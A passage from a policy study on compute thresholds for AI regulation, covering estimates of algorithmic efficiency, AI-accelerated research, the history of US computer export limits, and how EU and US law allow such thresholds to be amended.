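Loss on a standard text has another drawback, which is that it ignores everything developers do after pre-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability instead. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale. On this scale GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed that

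capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b the quality of the training methods. To estimate k without confusing the two, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168.

Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same gain through compute alone would take about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)), so K was falling roughly sixfold a year. This estimate is very sensitive to k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold annual fall in K, while the Llama 3.1 family gives a twentyfold fall. The full range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

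Overall, the leading models gained 0.55 a year on this scale. If methods supplied 0.30 of that, the formula would predict the remaining 0.25 if compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's direct estimate for frontier training runs, published in 2024, was four- to fivefold a year. So methods and compute contributed about equally in these years, whereas compute contributed more in the older data on loss.

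In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pools four estimates of efficiency, drawn from language-model training, image classification and the price of running models, and finds a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. In studying whether AI research could start to accelerate itself, Tadepalli found that uncertainty about efficiency affected the answer more than all the other uncertain quantities combined.

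| Study | What it holds fixed | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, compared with an LSTM, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Position on a scale of 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Tadepalli | Several measures, pooled | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |

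These differences compound. After three years, a gain of 2.1-fold a year cuts K by a factor of about 9, and a gain of 6-fold a year cuts it by a factor of 216.

### Why falling prices are a different quantity

A much larger estimate, in circulation since September 2026, comes from Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), which reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The full study, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and expresses the same trend as a fall of about 47 percent a quarter since 2023.

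This is the cost of using a model, and it depends on three things:

cost per answer = tokens per answer × operations per token × price per operation

The formula doesn't include training compute. The cost falls when chips get cheaper, when a model uses fewer words to reach an answer, or when a provider accepts a smaller profit, and none of these makes a comparable model easier to train.

Developers can even lower the cost of use by spending more on training. The model from the previous section has 289 billion parameters and uses 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Under the corrected version of DeepMind's formula, a model half that size could reach the same loss if its developer trained it on 2.7 times as much text. Producing each token would then take half as much compute, but training would take about a third more. Anyone who used the falling price to measure K would get the direction of the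 change wrong.

Tadepalli quotes an estimate from *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, that removes the effect of better hardware. With that effect removed, the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell 3.2-fold a year for open models, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. That is close to the estimates for training. The paper also reviews earlier work on prices, and the yearly falls it lists range from about 3-fold, on a competition mathematics test, to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. Roodman and Bye's leading example is far from their average. In January 2025, an OpenAI o3 model cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a fall of more than 80-fold a year.

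Prices still matter for risk, because they limit who can run a capable model and how many copies they can afford. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Such a card can hold a compressed model of around 30 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the European threshold.

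### Capability gained outside pre-training

Developers have found several ways to improve a model with few or no additional training operations. Reinforcement learning after pre-training is the most important. The scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025 gives a rough idea of its effect. GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1, with reasoning set to high, scores 2.28. Much of the difference presumably comes from reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning it makes possible. At the average value of k, a gain of 0.51 is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 21. With the values of k from the separate Llama families, the multiplier ranges from 13 to 70. Gundlach and colleagues cite a lower estimate from Epoch AI, that the change from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

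Part of that gain requires more compute at inference, because a reasoning model writes many more tokens for each answer. *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a 2023 Epoch AI study by Villalobos and Atkinson, treats training and inference compute as exchangeable in both directions. Halving a model's size, as in the example above, takes extra training compute but reduces the compute needed for each answer. Longer reasoning uses more compute for each answer but lets a model with less training give a better one. How much it helps depends on the task. It helps a great deal on a mathematics problem and hardly at all on a question of fact that the model never learned. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes inference making up for a hundredfold cut in training compute, but as an illustration, not a measurement.

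In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains abilities that would have taken more compute to learn from ordinary text, but the compute used to train the large model doesn't appear in the small model's own training run. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 estimate of efficiency for this reason. That makes the estimate cleaner, but it also removes some of the models most likely to fall below a compute threshold despite their abilities.

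Erben and colleagues conclude that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They point to reasoning, synthetic data and frequent updates, which make it hard to say when a developer has produced a new model. Legislators have partly dealt with these changes by also counting the compute used in later training, so a company can't stay below a threshold by moving compute there from pre-training, but they don't count inference compute.

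That omission is becoming more important. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding from November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Bengio and colleagues found that longer reasoning had helped most on complex tasks in mathematics, software engineering and science, the fields where regulators worry about misuse.

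### Whether the rate itself is steady

A regulator could cope with a rapidly falling K if it fell at a constant rate. The older data are not enough to tell whether it did. In 2024, Ho and colleagues looked for a one-time change of pace and found a pronounced speed-up only when they divided the data at the start of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. They warn that their method could easily miss a smaller change.

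The benchmark data suggest a more recent acceleration. When Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the leading models' capability, the slope rose in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 a year, a factor of 1.95. This falls just short of the doubling they required to detect an acceleration. That standard is also loose, because their method reported an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none. But METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, found something similar. Tadepalli quotes its figures, in which the length doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days from 2023 onwards.

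The strongest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's capability index, progress was 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure for well-specified tasks were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

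The baseline begins at almost the same time as the break in trend that the 2025 study found. If both results are right, frontier capability is now improving nearly four times as fast as it was before spring 2024.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. This is worse for compute thresholds than an acceleration driven by larger training runs, which a threshold would have captured.

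A moderate acceleration in capability growth can mean a much larger acceleration in the fall of K. On the 2025 scale, capability grew by 0.55 a year, with 0.25 coming from compute. If the total doubled to 1.10 while compute grew as before, better methods would have to contribute 0.85 instead of 0.30, and the yearly fall in K would go from sixfold to about 150-fold. If the total rose only 1.4 times, the fall would be about 22-fold. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because they apply a slope from three old model families to very different models. But they show that a regulator can infer little about next year's K from an average over the past decade.

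The size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

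Anthropic's own threshold for this situation is met when progress reaches twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The day after METR's report, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Four days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

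### What published models cannot reveal

All these studies depend on knowing how much compute went into each model, which frontier companies rarely disclose. Erben and colleagues note that, among developers of reasoning models, only DeepSeek had described its training methods and use of compute in detail, and that they relied partly on informal conversations with employees at other developers. Ho and colleagues took the slope for the sixfold estimate from twelve Llama models because they lacked enough data on other families. Observers therefore know most about open models, whose developers may use different methods from the leading companies.

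Growth in frontier compute has become harder to observe for the same reason. If the largest training runs had grown fourfold a year from the roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP of GPT-4 in March 2023, they would have passed 10^27 FLOP in early 2026. Yet most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. Either the largest runs have fallen behind the trend, or models trained with less than a tenth of the compute of the largest runs now compete with them. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because companies also spend compute budgets on experiments and on serving customers.

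A subtler problem is that compute and publication date are correlated. Later models tend to be both larger and better, so it is hard to tell statistically how much of the improvement came from methods and how much from scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this might reduce the 22,000-fold estimate by about a factor of ten. Experiments like theirs avoid the problem but have to use small models, so their results are limited by the dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues found.

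The choice of benchmark also matters. The collection behind the 2025 scale leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and a single number leaves out differences between models. Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall position predicted, and worse on one that required interpreting images. No study here measures how fast K has fallen for the abilities that legislators had in mind, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. K for those abilities could be falling faster or more slowly than the average.

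### Ordering, level and rate

The capability achievable with a fixed amount of compute has clearly not stayed constant. No study's central estimate is consistent with it staying the same from year to year, and 10^25 FLOP could produce a considerably more capable model in 2025 than in 2023. The rate of change is more useful, but only as a broad range, because central estimates run from twofold to sixfold a year, recent evidence points to an acceleration, and the most important past gains came in jumps.

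Compute's rough ordering of models from the same period has held up best. Epoch AI still maintains in *AI in 2030* that using more compute for training and inference is fundamentally what lets capabilities advance. But compute can't rank models that are close in capability. The ten most capable models in the 2025 study scored within about 0.2 of each other, a gap that roughly three times the compute would close. o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 2.16, while GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI released five months later without reasoning training, scored 2.09.

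If a new training method can improve a model as much as 10 or 20 times more compute would, a tenfold difference in compute between two models of the same year is no longer enough to tell which is more capable, though a hundredfold difference usually is. A regulator can therefore still use compute to separate the leading group from the great majority of models, provided the leading developers use largely the same methods.

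## Historical records: how computer export limits were revised

United States export law provides the longest record of a legal limit on computing power. From the early 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell computers above a set speed to certain countries. Officials raised the limit almost a thousandfold in eight years, and in 2006 they also changed the unit of measurement. They had no formula for how fast computers improve, so the case is a good test of whether frequent revision can make up for the lack of a stable scaling law.

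Export limits were originally set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like FLOP/s, this unit measures speed rather than the total number of operations. Officials calculated a machine's MTOPS from its hardware specifications, using a formula called composite theoretical performance. Speed was a proxy for military usefulness, since fast computers help governments design nuclear weapons, break codes and detect submarines.

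### The limits from 1991 to 2006

In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to control exports of the ten or so fastest computers, which they listed by name. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Departments of Commerce and Defense, describes how the two governments replaced the list in 1991 with a performance limit of 195 MTOPS. By early 1993 Silicon Graphics was building workstations that exceeded the limit, and an employee complained to President Clinton when he visited. The administration wanted to raise the limit to 2,000 MTOPS, but settled with Japan on 1,500.

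From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers by risk. The limits for Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, were the most disputed. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, describes most of the changes. The official notices include the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), a second notice with the same title that October, its *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) and a rule of March 2002. The same office, renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security, published the last change in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The table's figures from 1996 onwards are for Tier 3.

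| Announced or adopted | Limit in MTOPS | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Goodman and colleagues |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Goodman and colleagues |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military buyers | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers | Bureau of Export Administration |
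| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Bureau of Export Administration |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Bureau of Export Administration |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Bureau of Export Administration |
| April 2006 | New unit, with a limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops | Bureau of Industry and Security |

Ordinary computers were also improving quickly. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, which made them 30 to 60 times as fast as the slowest supercomputer under the 1991 definition. The faster ones would have needed a licence for any buyer in China as late as the summer of 1999.

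The limit followed this growth unevenly. It stayed the same for three and a half years after January 1996, then rose 27-fold for civilian buyers in five steps between July 1999 and January 2002. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them.

### A test with two bounds

Goodman and colleagues' study was a main basis for the 1996 limits. They argued that export controls make sense only if some important military problems require fast computers, hostile countries are able to work on those problems, and governments can actually keep the computers from them. A workable limit M then lies between two bounds:

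L(t) ≤ M < U(t)

L is the speed of the fastest computer that governments can't keep out of those countries, either because the countries build it themselves or because manufacturers sell too many, through too many dealers, for anyone to trace. U is the lowest speed above L that an important military use requires. A limit below L burdens exporters by restricting computers those countries can get anyway, while a limit above U allows the export of computers fast enough for at least one important military use.

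In mid-1995, Goodman and colleagues put L at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. Above it they found a group of research and development tasks starting at about 7,000 and a group of military operations, such as detailed weather forecasting, starting at about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore have worked, but not for long, because they expected L to reach about 7,600 in 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Their forecast assumed that a new model stays controllable for two years after launch, but they warned that some models might stay controllable for only one year.

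L rises with the computer market. The speed a given task requires tends to fall as algorithms improve, much as K(t) does for an AI capability. Once L exceeds the speed a task requires, export controls can no longer prevent that task, and U moves up to the next most demanding one. The gap between L and U can stay open for decades if new and more demanding uses keep appearing, though the uses that the controls prevent will change over time.

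Officials can revise the limits without a law of progress, because they only have to estimate two speeds and judge whether the gap between them will last until the next review. Goodman and colleagues doubted that detailed projections would be accurate for much more than a year, so they recommended a review at least every twelve months. They also described how the approach could fail, for instance if manufacturers stopped building special machines and assembled powerful ones from ordinary parts. This comes close to the earlier standard based on Mitchell's account of laws, which is a regularity that holds for a stated period and has known signs of failure.

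The government adopted the figure of 7,000 for civilian buyers but did not revise it each year. According to the study's forecast, uncontrollable machines would overtake this limit in 1997, two years before the President raised it. In 1998, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer wrote a follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, which the Commerce Department announced as "long-awaited". They concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker, because it was getting hard to find uses that were extremely important, within a hostile country's abilities, and impossible on uncontrollable machines.

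The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, now the Government Accountability Office, disputed how the first study had estimated L. In testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), GAO criticised the study for offering no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. It found that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restriction. The two sides were partly measuring different things, since Goodman and colleagues included American machines that were too common to trace, while GAO looked for foreign suppliers. The test doesn't need a law of progress, but people have to agree on what makes a machine uncontrollable, or they will disagree about whether there is a gap.

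### Notice to Congress

After the 1996 change, licence applications fell from 459 in 1995 to 125 in 1997. Congress then learned that the nuclear weapons complexes of Russia and China had obtained American computers. In November 1997 it passed a law requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If the Secretary of Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise this notification level, but had to send Congress a written justification and then wait 180 days.

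Sales to Tier 3 therefore had both a licence limit, which the President could raise almost at once, and a notification level, which lagged six months behind. The notification level of 6,500 MTOPS that he proposed in July 1999 took effect in February 2000, just as he announced the next increase. That increase, to 12,500, took effect on 14 August 2000, sixteen days before he announced another. *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of a Commerce Department report, dates the next change to the notification level to 28 February 2001, by which time the licence limit had already risen again, to 85,000.

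Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000. The 120 days that McLoughlin and Fergusson give as the earlier wait was the separate notice period for moving a country out of Tier 3. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security applied the 60-day wait to the new limit and the 120-day notice period to Bulgaria's move to a lower-risk tier.

The need for international agreement delayed revisions further. The United States coordinates these controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that had 33 member countries in 2002. When the President raised the American limit to 190,000 that January, the other members' limit was still 28,000. The group revised its list in December 2002, and the United States took another year to write the revision into its general rules, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

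For most of the longest delay, the three and a half years after January 1996, no waiting period was running, because the President hadn't yet proposed a new level. Goodman and colleagues had observed in 1995 that the government tended to put off reviews until industry had built up a great deal of pressure.

### The evidence for each increase

The 1997 law required each justification for a new limit to address whether foreign companies sold comparable computers, what military uses the computers no longer restricted would have, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO repeatedly found the justifications inadequate. In its February 2000 testimony, *Export Controls*, GAO reported that it could not assess the case for the July 1999 limits and that the government had not yet clearly stated which security interests the limits protected.

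GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) was harsher about the increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. In his justification, the President predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which could reach about 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002, and listed ten companies as producers. GAO contacted the companies and found that by May only one, Unisys, was making such a server. The prediction had come from the computer industry, and the Commerce Department had not formally studied it. Demand for such machines was also low. In 2001 the department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and approved all but one.

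Defense officials told GAO that they had chosen 190,000 based on the market and what the administration believed it could control, not on military uses. In terms of the two-bound test, the government estimated L poorly and ignored U. Computers at or below the new limit met 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing requirements.

The State Department accepted some of GAO's criticism but not its conclusion. It replied that the government could no longer control high-performance computing effectively, because people could link ordinary computers into a cluster and do most of the same work, perhaps a little more slowly. The Defense Department was divided. Its October 2001 study found that clusters did not match purpose-built machines, but some of its technology officials thought clusters could exceed 190,000 MTOPS. The 98 percent figure fits either view, because it does not show how much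 of what the new limit allowed was already within reach.

GAO was right about the evidence, even if the State Department was right about clusters. Officials kept the limit in line with computers on the market without establishing whether it still protected anything, so frequent revision did not ensure that the proxy served its purpose.

### Why officials replaced the unit

Raising a limit helps when all computers get faster together, but not when the measure ranks them wrongly, as MTOPS increasingly did. The formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had begun to perform in bulk for multimedia. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, this overstated their performance on scientific work by up to a factor of two. The formula also arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to many numbers at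 once and had the greatest military value. A collection of ordinary processors could therefore have the same rating as a much more useful machine.

Another problem was that the rules rated each computer separately, so a buyer could import many machines below the limit and join them into a cluster. GAO concluded in December 2000 that this made controls on individual machines ineffective.

The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on numbers at least 64 bits long, the format that demanding scientific work uses. It also gives more weight to vector processors. For a computer with n processors,

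APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is each processor's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, and W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops. A vector machine reaches the 0.75 limit at about 0.83 trillion operations a second, and a non-vector machine reaches it at 2.5 trillion. The Bureau described the lower weight as a rough approximation, based on how the two kinds of machine performed across a range of applications.

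This improved the ranking of individual machines but did not bring clusters under control. The Bureau chose 0.75 partly because China already had clusters of comparable capacity, built from ordinary parts. It removed controls on lower-end machines and kept them on specialised ones.

Replacing the unit took much longer than changing the number. Goodman and colleagues criticised the measure in a 1995 Stanford study. In 2000 and 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, all recommended dropping it. But the 1997 law specified the old measure, and the alternatives either were hard to define or required companies to disclose more about their products. In 2002 the State Department told GAO that other Wassenaar members would not accept adjusted gigaflops. In April 2005 the United States formally proposed a limit in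 weighted teraflops, a measure of much the same kind, and the members agreed to it that December. The United States changed its own rule in April 2006, a year after the proposal and more than ten years after the Stanford study.

### AI chips in 2022 and 2023

The United States redesigned its limits on AI chips much faster. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 scores 312 × 16, or 4,992. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, so the restriction did not cover it.

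In October 2023 the department dropped the data rate from the test. It kept the score of 4,800 and added a measure of performance density (the score divided by the chip's area) to stop companies from avoiding the limit by combining smaller chips. The new rule took effect that November, about thirteen months after the first. The department could move quickly because no statute fixed the measure and it didn't wait for Wassenaar. Changing the 4,800 figure alone would not have been a good remedy, because Nvidia had left the processing score unchanged and reduced the data rate, which mattered less to its customers.

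### What carries over to training compute

The computer export limits show that regulators can keep a legal threshold up to date with a fast-moving technology without relying on a scientific law. But every revision in the table raised the limit, as exporters wanted, and AI developers also have reason to prefer a higher threshold. The record is therefore encouraging for a threshold meant to follow the current leaders, but less so for one meant to catch a fixed capability, because industry is unlikely to press regulators on any need to lower it.

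The two-bound test could be adapted to training compute, though Goodman and colleagues designed it for hardware. The lower bound would be the compute below which there are too many models for a regulator to examine, and the upper bound would be K for a capability that is dangerous and not yet widespread. The lower bound rises as developers train more large models. If it rises at least fourfold a year, as the largest training runs did in the years up to 2024, and K falls by at least half each year, the gap narrows at least eightfold a year. Goodman and colleagues expected L for computers to rise only about fourfold over the second half of the 1990s, so the yearly review they considered sufficient could be too slow for AI.

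If the gap closes, a regulator can stop trying to prevent older uses and concentrate on the most advanced machines, as export officials did in practice. Erben and colleagues recommend something close to this for AI, but the export record suggests that somebody also has to check whether dangerous uses remain above the new limit.

Export officials rated single machines, while buyers got their computing power from clusters of them. Training-compute thresholds for AI have a very similar weakness, because they rate single models and miss capability gained through inference compute or distillation. Accounting for that capability requires another measure. The history of MTOPS suggests that naming one measure in a statute, as California, New York and Illinois have done with training compute, can delay its replacement for years.

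Computer exports were in some ways easier to regulate than AI. Officials could work out a computer's MTOPS rating from its hardware, without knowing what the buyer would do with it. To measure training compute, regulators depend largely on the developer's records and on rules about which operations to count. Checking how buyers used the machines was harder, and in 2002 the Commerce Department had more than 700 inspections outstanding in China.

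Export officials also had much less room than AI legislators have to set a limit low and raise it later. An export limit that was too low could cost manufacturers sales, so they fought low limits. One that was too high could put a machine in a weapons laboratory, and it took two years of negotiation before Russia agreed to move 16 IBM computers out of a nuclear weapons site. An AI threshold that is too low does little harm by comparison, so legislators can set it lower than they think necessary and raise it later.

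## Legal texts and rulemaking studies: how quickly a threshold can lawfully be changed

Setting a threshold low and raising it later works only if someone can lawfully raise it in time. The European Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation, while in California only the legislature can change the threshold. No US federal agency currently has a threshold to amend, but the general law on how agencies change their rules would apply to any threshold an agency later adopted.

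### The pacing problem

In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Marchant, Allenby and Herkert use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of law to change more slowly than technology. In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland attributes this partly to people who write rules often having in mind a snapshot of a technology that soon becomes outdated.

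Two American statutes show what can happen when Congress writes a rule into law and the science or standard behind it later changes. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Researchers later learned that a large share of chemicals can cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts enforced the text as written, and Congress did not remove pesticide residues from the ban until 1996. In 1990 Congress set duties for regions that exceeded an ozone limit of 0.12 parts per million, with stricter duties for regions further above it, although the same law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the limit every five years. When the EPA replaced the limit in 1997, the duties no longer matched it, and years of litigation followed.

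David Collingridge described a more general difficulty in 1980. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people can control a technology early on but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control "has become costly and slow". Collingridge's main remedy was to keep decisions corrigible, which means keeping other options open, watching for mistakes and preferring choices that are easy to undo.

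By that standard, a compute threshold should be easy to change. If it rises from 10^25 to 10^26, the companies affected mostly have to change their compliance plans, not rebuild factories. Most of the difficulty of correcting the number comes from legal procedure, which legislators can choose when they write the law. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore recommends that any threshold come with a mechanism for updating it.

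### How the European Commission can change the number

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act amends non-essential parts of a law under a power that the law gives the Commission. Article 97, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI Delegation of Power and Committee Procedure*, sets out the procedure.

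1. The Commission prepares a draft and consults experts chosen by each member state. They advise but have no veto. The Commission also normally gives the public four weeks to comment.
2. The Commission adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, at the same time.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object. Either can extend the period by another three months.
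4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so sooner if both say that they won't object.

An objection is hard to organise because it takes a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. Either body can reject the new number, but neither can substitute its own. So an amendment will probably apply within three to six months of the Commission adopting it, though the preparation before adoption has no time limit.

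The Commission received this power for five years from 1 August 2024 and must report on it at least nine months before the period ends. The power renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. Either institution can revoke the power at any time, effective the day after the decision is published. Revocation wouldn't cancel amendments already in force, so the threshold would stay at its latest value until a new law changed it.

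It is less clear what would make the Commission start. Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, an analysis from the law firm Pinsent Masons, reads Article 51(3) as a statutory duty to change the threshold when necessary. But the duty has no deadline, and the Commission makes the first judgement about when a change is necessary. In 2025 its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. The first is a reason to raise the threshold and the second a reason to lower it, but the Commission has so far done neither.

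Even a firm deadline doesn't guarantee action. A 2012 EU law on biocides (chemicals that kill pests and germs) required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting substances by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the date, Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court ruled in 2015 that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, almost four years late. Sweden could point to a missed deadline, but a government that sued over the AI threshold would have to convince a court that a revision had become necessary, when informed people disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

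Ordinary legislation isn't always much slower than the delegated procedure. The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted them as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. They were in a hurry because duties they wanted to postpone would otherwise have applied from August. Under the delegated procedure, the Commission doesn't have to win votes in both institutions, which probably matters more than the few months saved.

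The Commission can revise its 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models even more quickly. That threshold is set in guidelines, which the Commission can change without using the Article 97 procedure, although guidelines don't bind the courts.

### What counts as a non-essential element

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law may let the Commission amend or supplement only its "non-essential elements", and it must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. Parliament and the Council must decide the essential elements themselves. In a 2012 case about the surveillance of sea borders, the Court of Justice explained that provisions are essential if adopting them requires the legislature to make political choices by weighing conflicting interests.

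Setting a number can involve such a choice. In 2016 the Commission introduced road tests for car emissions and allowed new diesel cars to emit up to 2.1 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides during the tests, or 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged this. The General Court ruled in 2018 that the limits were an essential element, which the Commission had no power to change. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2022 because the cities had no right to sue, so it did not decide whether the limits were essential.

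The AI threshold is easier to defend as non-essential. The car law had let the Commission adapt the tests, whereas Article 51(3) expressly allows it to amend the threshold itself. Recital 111, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, also describes 10^25 as an initial threshold. The political choice is arguably in Article 51(1), which singles out models with high-impact capabilities for extra duties. The threshold only creates a rebuttable presumption that a model has those capabilities.

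Raising the number tenfold would therefore probably be lawful. The Commission is probably limited more by the purpose of its power than by the size of the change. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, they grow tenfold in about 20 months, so a tenfold increase could just keep the threshold in step with them. The Commission would have a weaker legal case if it raised the number mainly to spare companies paperwork, an outcome Out-Law thought would fit the EU's current push to cut regulatory burdens. A threshold so high that no model could reach it would undo the legislature's decision to have such a presumption.

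Replacing compute with another measure is legally riskier. Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the thresholds and "supplement benchmarks and indicators", and under the recital, benchmarks are also meant to be used alongside compute. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that amending and supplementing are different powers. A power to supplement lets the Commission add rules in a separate act, but not alter the text of the law. The Commission could probably create a benchmark test that applies alongside the compute threshold. Deleting compute from Article 51(2) and inserting a loss score or a spending total would require a very broad reading of "amend the thresholds", and new legislation would be safer.

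Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, the Commission can also use delegated acts to update the Annex XIII criteria for designating individual models. It could add inference compute to those criteria, for example. But it would then have to decide on each model separately, so the change wouldn't restore automatic coverage.

### How a US federal agency would have to proceed

If Congress told a federal agency to set a compute threshold and keep it current, the agency would normally have to follow section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which Yackee and Yackee (2012) describe in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, and then publishes a final rule that responds to the important ones. It must follow the same steps to change one number in an existing rule as to write a long new one. If the rule is significant, a White House office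 usually reviews it before the agency publishes the proposal and again before it publishes the final version.

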